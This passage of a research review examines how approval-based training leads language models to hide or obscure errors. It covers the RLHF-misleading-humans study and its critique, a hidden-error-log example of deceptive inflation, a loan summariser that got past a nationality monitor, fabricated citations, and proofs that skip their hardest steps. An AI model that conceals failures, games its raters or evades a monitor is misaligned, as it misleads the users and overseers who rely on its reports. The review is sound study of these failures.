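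Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured both versions, with and without training. In the training version, a small language model answered grade-school maths problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by having it answer with little reasoning. After two rounds of training on those judgements, the judge's approval rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

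Zhou tested whether the answers had changed or only the judge by showing the original judge the new answers to 128 of the problems. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. Selective removal can't explain this, because it never increases the number of approved errors. In a control run that rewarded matching the known solution, the gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than one point.

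In the version without training, a small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and a judge chose among them. Approval exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points when there was one program to choose from and by 59 points when there were sixteen, though the chosen programs passed their tests only slightly more often (29%, up from 27%). Choosing alone can therefore create a large gap between approval and correctness. Since the training runs used maths rather than code, this experiment doesn't establish that they only selected among existing errors. Zhou describes the training as manufacturing convincing errors, and some of those errors may have been new.

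The evidence in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points more clearly to selection. The study trained three small models on 250 programming tasks. In one arm, rewards were based on the tasks' original tests, about three per task. In the other, they were based on about 105 automatically generated tests per task. For the model the study examined most closely, 14.5% of the programs rewarded under the original tests in the first quarter of training failed the generated tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter. An audit found that about half of the programs that failed were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the generated tests.

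The study then sampled programs from the untrained models and kept the incorrect ones that passed the short tests. On 9 of the 11 most persistent failures, these programs gave the same characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' programs did. The share also did not grow in a run of 800 steps, twice the original length.

The selection model predicts a flat share in this setting. A fixed set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so that program gets the same reward as a correct one and the ratio between them stays constant. The number of such programs per attempt can still increase as more programs pass overall. In the longer run, one estimate showed an increase in one of the two model families, but another estimate of the same trend was consistent with no change.

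These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the formula applies only loosely. The same caution applies to large systems because, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, many algorithms in use only approximate the penalised objective. A long training run could also teach a model general habits that no table of fixed answers can represent, such as leaving awkward cases out of its summaries.

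### When the model makes an error harder to find

A model can make an error harder to detect without changing the error itself, because it also writes the surrounding text. So far we have treated each error's chance of detection as fixed, but the model can lower it by giving a variable a meaningless name or surrounding a false step with ten true ones. Wen and colleagues found that models wrote less readable programs after training on approval.

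The same formula shows where this should happen. Suppose a model is right half the time, writes obscurely 10% of the time whether it is right or wrong, and raters catch 90% of plainly written errors but 10% of obscure ones. They approve right answers in either style. With 1/β at 4:

| | Plain, right | Obscure, right | Plain, wrong | Obscure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
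| After training | 82.4% | 9.2% | 2.3% | 6.1% |

The share of answers written obscurely stays at 10% among right answers but rises from 10% to 73% among wrong ones, because obscurity earns a reward only when it hides an error. Selection alone is enough to produce this change too. If raters disliked obscure writing even when the answer was right, right answers would become plainer while wrong ones could still become more obscure.

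A test that sorts questions by subject would show nothing unusual here, because the error rate fell from 50% to 8% and the subject stayed the same. Planting errors in the trained model's right answers and counting how many raters catch would not be enough either, because those answers are no more obscure than before.

To detect this kind of placement, researchers need raters to check the model's own wrong answers, both as written and in a plain rewrite by an editor who doesn't know which answers are wrong. Suppose raters catch 60% of the baseline's errors in the original wording and 65% in the plain rewrite, but 30% and 65% of the trained model's. The trained model's errors are then about as hard to catch as the baseline's when written plainly, but raters miss an extra 30 percentage points of them because of its wording.

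Errors planted in right answers are still a useful comparison. If raters miss more of those too, the model has started writing more densely in general, which may be a side effect of longer or more technical answers. A drop in detection only in wrong answers is much stronger evidence that the reward favoured hiding errors. That result still needs to be compared with the ground-truth arm on the same problems, because a reward for correctness alone made solutions harder to follow in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues.

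### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues analyse a related situation in which the rater can judge the work but sees only some of it. An assistant does many things in the background, and the rater reads a log. The rater uses the log to form beliefs about what happened, then prefers the run with the higher expected value under those beliefs.

Each run then has a true value and an apparent value. Overestimation is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true one, and underestimation is the shortfall when the true value is higher. Averaged over everything a policy does,

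apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with some reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has more overestimation than the reference and looks better to the rater.
- Overjustification: the policy has less underestimation than the reference but is really worse. It has given something up to make a good impression.

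Their theorem compares the policy that is truly best with the policy that looks best to the rater. If the truly best policy doesn't look best, and the best-looking one isn't truly best, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the left side of the equation goes up. The right side can go up only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

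In the example of the hidden error messages, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then must decide whether to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. If it tries the installation normally, the log records any failure. If it tries with error messages switched off, a failure leaves no trace, and the log looks as if the assistant had stopped after the drivers.

The drivers are worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding the failure costs the user a further r points. Let h be the rater's suspicion, on finding nothing in the log about CUDA, that a failure was hidden. The rater then values the silent log at 1 − h(5 + r) and an honest record of failure at −4. Hiding pays whenever

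h < 5 / (5 + r)

When r is 5, for instance, hiding raises the rater's score unless the rater thinks the chance of concealment is at least 50%. If the rater puts that chance at 10% and the installation works half the time, honest logging is worth 3.5 points and the rater scores it correctly. Switching off the messages is worth only 1 point, but the rater scores it at 5.5, so training reinforces it.

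The installation fails half the time either way, so comparing failure rates before and after training would show no difference. The only change is that the failure is harder to see, which makes this a case of a model obscuring its errors.

Overjustification appears in a second example, where the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If the rater distrusts silence, the assistant learns to print a long report the user doesn't want. If the rater is more trusting, the assistant can skip NumPy and still get credit for installing it. When the installation works half the time and the unwanted report loses the assistant 1 point, the assistant switches between these behaviors at the point where the rater believes silence has a 30% chance of meaning success. Both behaviors are bad, so telling raters to be more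 suspicious doesn't solve the problem in general.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by simulation. Every run of the CUDA example matched the prediction, as did all but four runs of the NumPy example. When they also gave the learning algorithm information about what the rater could and couldn't see, it learned the truly best behaviour in three of four test cases. In the remaining case, the rater's choices didn't contain enough information for any algorithm to distinguish a hidden success from an ordinary one.

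The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that comparison data is unlimited, and that training finds the best-looking policy. It also assumes that raters calculate expected values and choose accordingly, with some noise. Lang and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic but optimistic, because they expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people. The theorem doesn't predict how large either failure will be.

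It also doesn't cover the three-answer example. A model that always answered correctly would earn full approval there, so the policy that is actually best also looks best to raters. Hidden errors survive only because the penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Real training has such a penalty or stops early, so raters' blind spots can cause harm even when honest work would score highest.

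The definition of deceptive inflation is still useful in that example if the baseline model is the reference, because it then separates the two cases roughly where the error rates do. Under approval training, approved errors rise from 22.0% to 22.3% of all answers and total approval rises from 62% to 96%, so the trained model barely qualifies. In the removal example, approved errors fall from 15% to 10%, so the trained model doesn't qualify.

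### Which of these is misleading?

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as deception. On one view, an output is deceptive if optimisation favoured it because of its effect on raters. Lang and colleagues take this position, borrowing a definition of deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also starts from how a system's behaviour affects others, and objects that accounts that assume a fully rational deceiver overlook deception that arises from accidents of training. Some philosophers agree. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites Carson for the view that someone can deceive without believing the claim to be false.

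The best argument for this view is based on what explains the errors. A stick insect knows nothing about birds, but it looks like a stick because birds ate the insects they noticed. Similarly, a hidden error that has risen from 20% to 25% is common because raters approved it, and it would be rare if they had caught it. Rater approval doesn't explain an ordinary mistake in this way. The person relying on the answer is equally misinformed whatever went on inside the model, and researchers can measure the effect without first settling whether a language model has beliefs.

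The stricter view requires the model to have information showing that the answer is wrong. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system knows, with the intent to mislead and to achieve some objective. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. The stricter view is closer to ordinary usage. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the standard philosophical account treats deception as intentional, so a person who misleads someone by accident hasn't deceived them.

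Shkolnikov illustrates the point with two coins. One decides whether a system trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits to the trade. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like a cover-up even though the coins are unconnected. The example is a good reason not to judge by a single transcript, but it is weaker against the view based on optimisation, because nobody chose the coins for their ability to fool anyone. Shkolnikov's second comparison fits trained models better. A person is handed a misleading script and told to read it out, and the listener is deceived by a strategy that came from the script, not the reader.

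The stricter view is attractive in practice because the remedy depends on what the model knows. Suppose a model writes the median program that fails on lists of even length. If it doesn't understand the even case, developers need a more capable model or better tests. If it can state the rule for even lists but wrote the faulty program anyway, they can try to train it to report what it knows. A model with such knowledge might also use it in situations its raters never encountered, whereas a habit picked up through selection may not carry over. Few people would accuse a student of misleading anyone by copying a wrong formula from a textbook the teacher also uses, even though the student passed the test undeservedly.

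In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals that runs between these positions. The bottom level includes camouflage. The middle level includes a dog that whines at the door as though it needs to go out, then plays in the garden, perhaps only because whining has worked before. The top level includes a poker player who bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. They reserve their proposed detectors for the top level because, they argue, developers can find and correct simpler kinds of deception by watching behaviour.

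Trained models are hard to place on this scale. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself. The training data favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a reflex for harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely but say that confirming this would take further investigation.

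An investigation would change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and test whether its behaviour changes in response. Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with equally false statements that don't, such as denying a trade that happened and admitting to one that didn't. A model that favours both is merely unreliable, but favouring only the advantageous falsehood is evidence that the advantage matters. In experiments on two families of models, he found some behaviour that looked deceptive but had no such mechanism behind it. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a falsehood.

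Asking the model afterwards is less reliable than it seems, because a follow-up question adds new text to the model's input and changes the state from which it answers. In Shkolnikov's example, a model is told to pick a secret number and reply only "DONE". If it later answers "7", that doesn't prove it had chosen 7 earlier. Similarly, a correct explanation of the even case shows that the model can work out the rule when asked, but not whether that knowledge played any part when it wrote the faulty program. The answer could also differ from one faulty program to the next.

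## The main experiment on models trained on fallible ratings

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) ran the best-known test of whether training on fallible judgements makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained small models on imitations of human approval, then had people judge the models' work under a time limit. A later critique undermines much of the reading half of the experiment, but not the main result of the programming half.

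### A reading task and a programming task

The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two answer options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chooses an answer and argues for it. The gold label comes from three to five people who answered without a time limit. The programming task uses the APPS benchmark, and the model writes a Python program for a difficult problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests, which average 34 per problem.

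The baseline models were versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned on example answers. Wen and colleagues trained them further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model that predicts people's verdicts on answers and their arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models.
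- For programming, a reward of 1 if the program passes the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

Raters in the pilot study mostly ran a few simple tests. The programming reward imitates them by using the simplest tests, meaning those that the largest number of baseline programs pass. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. The correlation for the full set of tests was only 0.49.

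Human raters took part only after the models had been trained. Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they hired ten students with Python experience. Readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, so they had more reason to be careful than most raters do. They didn't know which model had written the work they were judging.

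### More approval, similar accuracy

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each comparison. The baseline and the trained model were both right on 100 of them and both wrong on another 100, and only one model was right on the remaining 50. The researchers reweighted the results to match the full set of questions, except for the false positive rate, which they calculated only on questions that both models got wrong.

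| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. The false positive rate compares answers to the same questions, so harder questions can't explain its rise. Lazier raters can't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

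Each comparison includes about 100 questions that both models got wrong. If each output received one verdict, the 95% interval is about 5 to 32 points for the programming increase and about 10 to 37 points for each of the two reading increases. Only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rate is barely significant when each person counts as one observation (p = 0.049).

Selective removal alone can't produce these results, because it would turn some visible errors into right answers and raise accuracy. The baseline programming model was right about 35% of the time, so roughly 19% of all its programs were wrong but approved (65% × 29.6%). With accuracy unchanged, that share rose to about 31% after training. These estimates are rough because the false positive rates come from a selected set of questions, but the share clearly increased. Programs with errors that raters caught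 were mostly replaced by programs with errors they missed.

### What changed in the wrong answers

The most direct evidence of where errors are located is that the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, though training had never used those tests. The baseline's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. For one problem, raters missed the errors in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The baseline's program passed 58.3%, but it was clearly laid out, and raters could easily find the faulty function.

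Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what people will test. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs that handle simple inputs, and raters also try simple inputs, so the remaining failures are on inputs that neither covers. Under both explanations, the errors are on inputs that raters don't try.

The trained model also wrote fewer lines that might reach outside a list, a mistake that raters often looked for first. In a problem about a cinema clerk who has to give change, the baseline's program looked up the banknotes of the two previous customers even when there were none, and raters caught the error from that line. In Python, this kind of error often reads from the wrong end of the list instead of causing a crash. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake and passed all five tests that its rater wrote.

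The third finding is that the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces into which programmers divide their work. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which those programs tended to pass. Wen and colleagues measured these differences, whereas they support the other two findings only with examples. But they measured only wrong programs, so the model's style may have changed in its correct programs too.

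Every error in the reading task is a wrong choice between two options, so training could change only the argument for that choice. Both the baseline and the trained model invented evidence. The baseline's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's included plausible statistics. One baseline argument switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model stayed consistent, and its false causal claims were subtler.

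Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of these errors inside the programming model, using a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A detector of this type had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a deliberately sabotaged model, but on the approval-trained model the detector did little better than guessing. The approval-trained model may have had no internal information that its programs were wrong, or the detector may have missed that information.

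### The missing error rate

None of these measurements gives separate error rates for hard-to-check and easy-to-check parts, so the experiment doesn't measure skew. The false positive rate can rise because errors move to places that are harder to check or because the writing around them becomes harder to follow.

The programming data could supply the missing figures. Each problem has about 34 tests, and each test runs the program on one input, so researchers could treat the program's behaviour on each input as a part that is right or wrong. They would score each input by how likely raters are to try something like it. They could then compare failure rates on likely and unlikely inputs before and after training, using the regression for skew with problems as clusters.

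Wen and colleagues' ranking of tests from simple to complex would be a poor verifiability score. It is based on the baseline's pass rates, so a skew calculated from it would be confounded by difficulty. The tests that raters wrote are a better basis for the score because they show directly what people try. However, a rater who has just read a program may aim a test at its weak point. Tests that other people write from the problem statement alone would avoid this.

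The 250 problems in the human study give too few programs for a precise estimate, but researchers can generate more. The trained programming model is public, on a page titled *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and so is a fine-tuned checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning. Once researchers had scored the inputs, a computer could test thousands of new programs from each model without further human judgements. The reading task would take more human work, because somebody would have to label every claim in every argument.

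### Training on all the tests

An appendix describes training with rewards based on ground truth. The reading reward depended only on choosing the right answer, and the programming reward depended on passing all of a problem's tests instead of the two simplest. People then judged the results on a random 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the approval rewards. Raters of the programs also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

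The programming comparison is the cleaner of the two because its arms start from the same model and differ in how many tests a program must pass. People struggled mainly with code from the arm trained on two tests. If reinforcement learning always left behind hard-to-see errors, or made all code confusing, they should have struggled with both arms.

The reading comparison is weaker, because the ground-truth arm's unconvincing arguments often left raters unsure. Wen and colleagues counted only confidence above 50% as approval, so they recorded an "unsure" verdict as a rejection even if the rater had found no error.

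Because the baseline got only about half of the 160 questions wrong, the estimates for this arm are less precise than the main ones. The appendix gives no readability figures for the baseline, so we can't tell whether the two-test reward made the code more tangled or whether any reinforcement learning on these problems would have.

### Stories the model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the most serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The released baseline already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

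The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before the model saw it. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86–88% of cases. A model that answered the remaining 12–14% correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56–57% of the time, so training the model to read the shortened stories better could not have raised accuracy much, whatever reward was used.

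The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the trained model's argument, but never the story, so it couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. The trained model could most reliably increase its reward by arguing better for a guess.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, training on the reward model's approval raised accuracy from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%, perhaps because some early responses ran out of space before reaching an answer.

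In a further run they kept the new model and instructions but again withheld most of the story. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but no longer fell while the reward rose. The original pattern disappeared while the information was still missing, so the change of model or of instructions must have contributed. This complicates their summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing information. They didn't test the two changes separately because each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days.

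The critique has other limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and repeated none of the human judgements. They checked whether reward rose as accuracy fell, not whether the remaining errors became more convincing. In the corrected run, wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total. People might approve a larger share of that 28% than they did of the original 51%, as selective removal predicts, but nobody asked them to judge the new answers.

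For programming, Chandna and colleagues inspected the code but did not retrain the model. The code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected 30% of them by one of their counts and 35% by another. It also limited each program to 384 tokens. They argue that the limit on program length may have encouraged denser code, and that a model that can't see the whole problem may write more complicated programs to cover cases the description might have mentioned. In their first posted version, from December 2025, they added that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect.

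### The reply, and what remains of the evidence

Wen's team replied alongside that first version. They called the experiment a "model organism", a case constructed to study a problem, and said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had not prompted the model to deceive people, fine-tuned it on deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They said that cutting long inputs is common in popular reinforcement learning software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest labs may still have to do it. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because people with little time can't check a long article either.

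That last argument has some force, because a judge who can't consult the source has the kind of blind spot that the skew is supposed to reveal. But it doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer the question. The paper also contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked, and readers would not have guessed from that contrast that the model rarely saw enough of the story. Calling the set-up a model organism concedes part of the criticism.

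The reading results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper makes. When a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't check the argument, training makes the argument more convincing, and it also fools people who have the passage and three minutes. This is useful to know because some real tasks are like that. But the results don't show how often the same thing happens when the model could have found the right answer, which is what the reward mostly taught it to do in the corrected run.

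The programming results are more secure. A model that can't see the whole problem will write more wrong programs, but that doesn't explain why its wrong programs would get past raters more often than the baseline's. If the ground-truth arm used the same length limits, as seems likely, those limits can't explain why its false positive rate rose so much less. The finding that errors lie on inputs raters don't try also holds, although it still rests on examples. The finding about tangled code is the least secure of the three, because the limit on program length is a plausible cause and there is no comparison with correct programs or the ground-truth arm.

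### Later experiments

No one appears to have repeated the human part of the study. The closest later experiment on programs, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained one arm on a short set of tests and the other on a long set, much like Wen's programming arms but without the human raters. Its result was much milder than Wen's. After 400 steps, the copy trained on the long set was only 0.20 points ahead on new problems (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

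That study also tested whether weak checking predicts where training will reward faulty programs. It sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the short tests but failed the long ones. Tasks with more such programs also tended to have more of them rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. But the untrained model already made these errors, whereas the wrong programs from Wen's baseline typically failed the first test a rater wrote. The tasks may explain this difference. APPS problems are harder, and Wen's reward used only the two easiest of about 34 tests, which left far more behaviour unchecked.

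Stronger tests can matter more in longer work. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained coding agents on the same tasks with either the original tests or tests strengthened to reject known shortcuts. The agents trained with the strengthened tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while those trained with the original tests had scored no higher than 55.5 by step 350. These scores measure overall success, so they don't show whether the second group's extra failures were in places the original tests missed.

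Evidence from ordinary prose agrees with Wen's reading results but has a similar gap. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of its responses, well above the baseline. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements. An unverified claim is one the reader hasn't been able to check, but it may still be true, so a higher rate of them shows that the text has become harder to check without showing that it contains more errors.

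The models in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) come closest to the set a proper test needs. They are three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: the version before the extra reinforcement learning, a copy rewarded for passing tests, and a copy rewarded by a stronger AI judge. Each version wrote 128 answers to each of 421 programming questions, or 53,888 answers per version. The study uses them to examine how AI judges score code, including invalid Python that can't run. The same three versions could show whether the copy trained on a judge's approval fails more often than the others on inputs the judge overlooks. Researchers would first have to plant errors in correct programs and record which ones the judge catches.

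## Citations, proof steps and agents' reports of their own work

The experiments on approval training mostly used models of a few billion parameters. Much stronger models now write cited research reports, mathematical proofs and summaries of their own work. Several teams have checked these closely enough to locate the errors, many of which are where a hurried rater would miss them. But nearly all of this evidence comes from finished products, with no baseline model or ground-truth arm for comparison.

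### Citations that open but don't support the claim

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four early generative search engines, which answered questions in prose with citations (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*). Annotators rated how helpful each answer seemed, then opened the cited pages to check whether the pages supported the sentences that cited them.

| Search engine | Citations that supported their sentence | Perceived helpfulness, out of 5 |
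|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Engines whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (r = −0.96). With only four engines, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this strong about 4% of the time.

If those helpfulness ratings had been the training reward, they would have favoured the engine with the worst citations. Liu and colleagues think copying explains this pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which kept its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. So the annotators weren't necessarily fooled, since the other engines may have seemed more helpful because they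 answered the question.

Later studies separate invented sources, which a program can often detect in seconds, from real sources that don't support the claim.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses were invented. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for testing links, the rate of dead links fell below 1% for all three, with GPT-5.1's dropping from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool doesn't check a page's content, so it can remove invented sources without making the remaining citations more accurate.

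Biomedical research agents rarely invent sources. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checked 4,863 citations and found that only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. When a model judged the rest, it marked 15.9% as leading to the wrong paper. The figure was 10.6% with a judge from a different model family. In one case, an agent gave a roughly correct figure for a vaccine's efficacy and named the right trial, but attached the identifier of an ophthalmology study. The rate of fabrication also varies by field. Jeong cites an earlier dataset of mathematical writing in which almost 54% of references were fabricated.

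Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, a study from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, put 14 models through three successively harder checks. Four of them show the general pattern:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
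| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column may be too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the method applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to support. A model did the judging, though the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

### Why the gap between links and support isn't yet a skew

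That table does not by itself show that errors gather where checking is slow, because dead links and unsupported claims are different kinds of error, and avoiding them takes different abilities. A model with a search tool can copy an address, but matching a claim to its source requires understanding the source and keeping track of which of perhaps a hundred pages the claim came from.

Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls, mostly searches, that two models could make for a report. With GPT-5.4, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% at two calls to 16.7% at 150. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Nobody retrained either model between conditions, so the extra errors came from having more material to keep track of.

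Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* by tracing errors to their origin. They studied open-source research systems in which one agent summarises web pages, another combines the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. They sampled sentences from each agent and compared them with the material that agent had received.

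Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences. In the AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62% of sentences. In another system, MS-Agent, the smallest model had the lowest error rate (0.9%), apparently because it had the easiest job. A larger model that wrote the report's chapters made mistakes in 61.6% of sentences. A model again judged the sentences, and it matched the human verdict exactly on 76% of 50 sentences.

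Combining sources is therefore hard to do, and it is also hard to check, because a rater has to open several documents to find where one sentence came from. This makes it an everyday example of the difficulty confound.

Researchers testing for a skew would have to compare the same kind of error across sources that differ only in how easily a rater can consult them. They could give a model the full text of a free one-page summary and of a long report behind a paywall, and ask it for one claim from each. If the passages are equally easy to understand, the model's task is about the same for both, but a rater with three minutes can check only the claim from the summary. Annotators with access to both full texts would then judge whether each source supports the claim drawn from it.

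The researchers would repeat this with the model from before approval training and with a copy rewarded for citations that such annotators confirm. These five citation studies all tested finished systems, so none can show whether approval training moved errors towards sources that raters don't open.

### Steps that a proof passes over

One advantage of proofs over citations in this test is that everything needed to check a proof is supposed to be on the page. How hard a proof is to check therefore depends more on the argument and how the model presents it than on the rater's access to documents.

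The most careful human checking of recent proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems whose solutions they have found but not published. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten such problems to four systems in late May. About 30 experts refereed the 39 resulting proofs, two or three to each proof, without knowing which system had written it. At least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems.

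Referees repeatedly complained that the systems wrote out routine parts in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps, which is close to what the skew hypothesis predicts. The systems sometimes asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" or cited papers that didn't contain it. On a probability problem, two of the rejected proofs depended on lemmas (intermediate results) that their cited sources did not appear to contain, and referees constructed a counterexample to one of these lemmas. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro credited an earlier paper with a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and then easily deduced the answer.

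Other errors were in plain view. Another system's attempt at the same geometry problem stated two false inequalities on its first page, and a referee refuted them by noting that the two sides of each grow at different rates when the shapes are enlarged. A third system wrote that it had not proved the main result. The recurring complaint also summarizes many reports without counting how many errors were in explicit steps and how many were in skipped ones.

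Even if such a count confirmed the complaint, raters' approval would be only one possible cause. A proof is most likely to fail at its hardest step, whoever writes it. A model that can't prove that step has nothing to write out in detail, so the passage will be short as well as wrong. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) suggests another cause, which is that routine steps recur in training text while new ones don't. If so, a model would elaborate the routine parts before any rater had judged it.

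The prompt may have contributed too. The instructions OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro included the line "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model that follows this instruction and can't prove a step has little option but to assert it without proof.

First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, changed the incentives. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, of the ten problems, ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and submitted nothing for five others. Because Siege declined so many problems, researchers would again need to count errors both per problem and per submitted proof.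 The problems also changed between batches, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether systems bluff less often under the new scoring.

### Whether "clearly" marks the error

One way to look for skipped steps in a proof is to search for phrases that signal them, such as "clearly", "well known" or "a standard result". Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, tried this on eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three problems from First Proof's first batch. All eight were wrong, and a manual audit found that each depended on at least one important unjustified claim.

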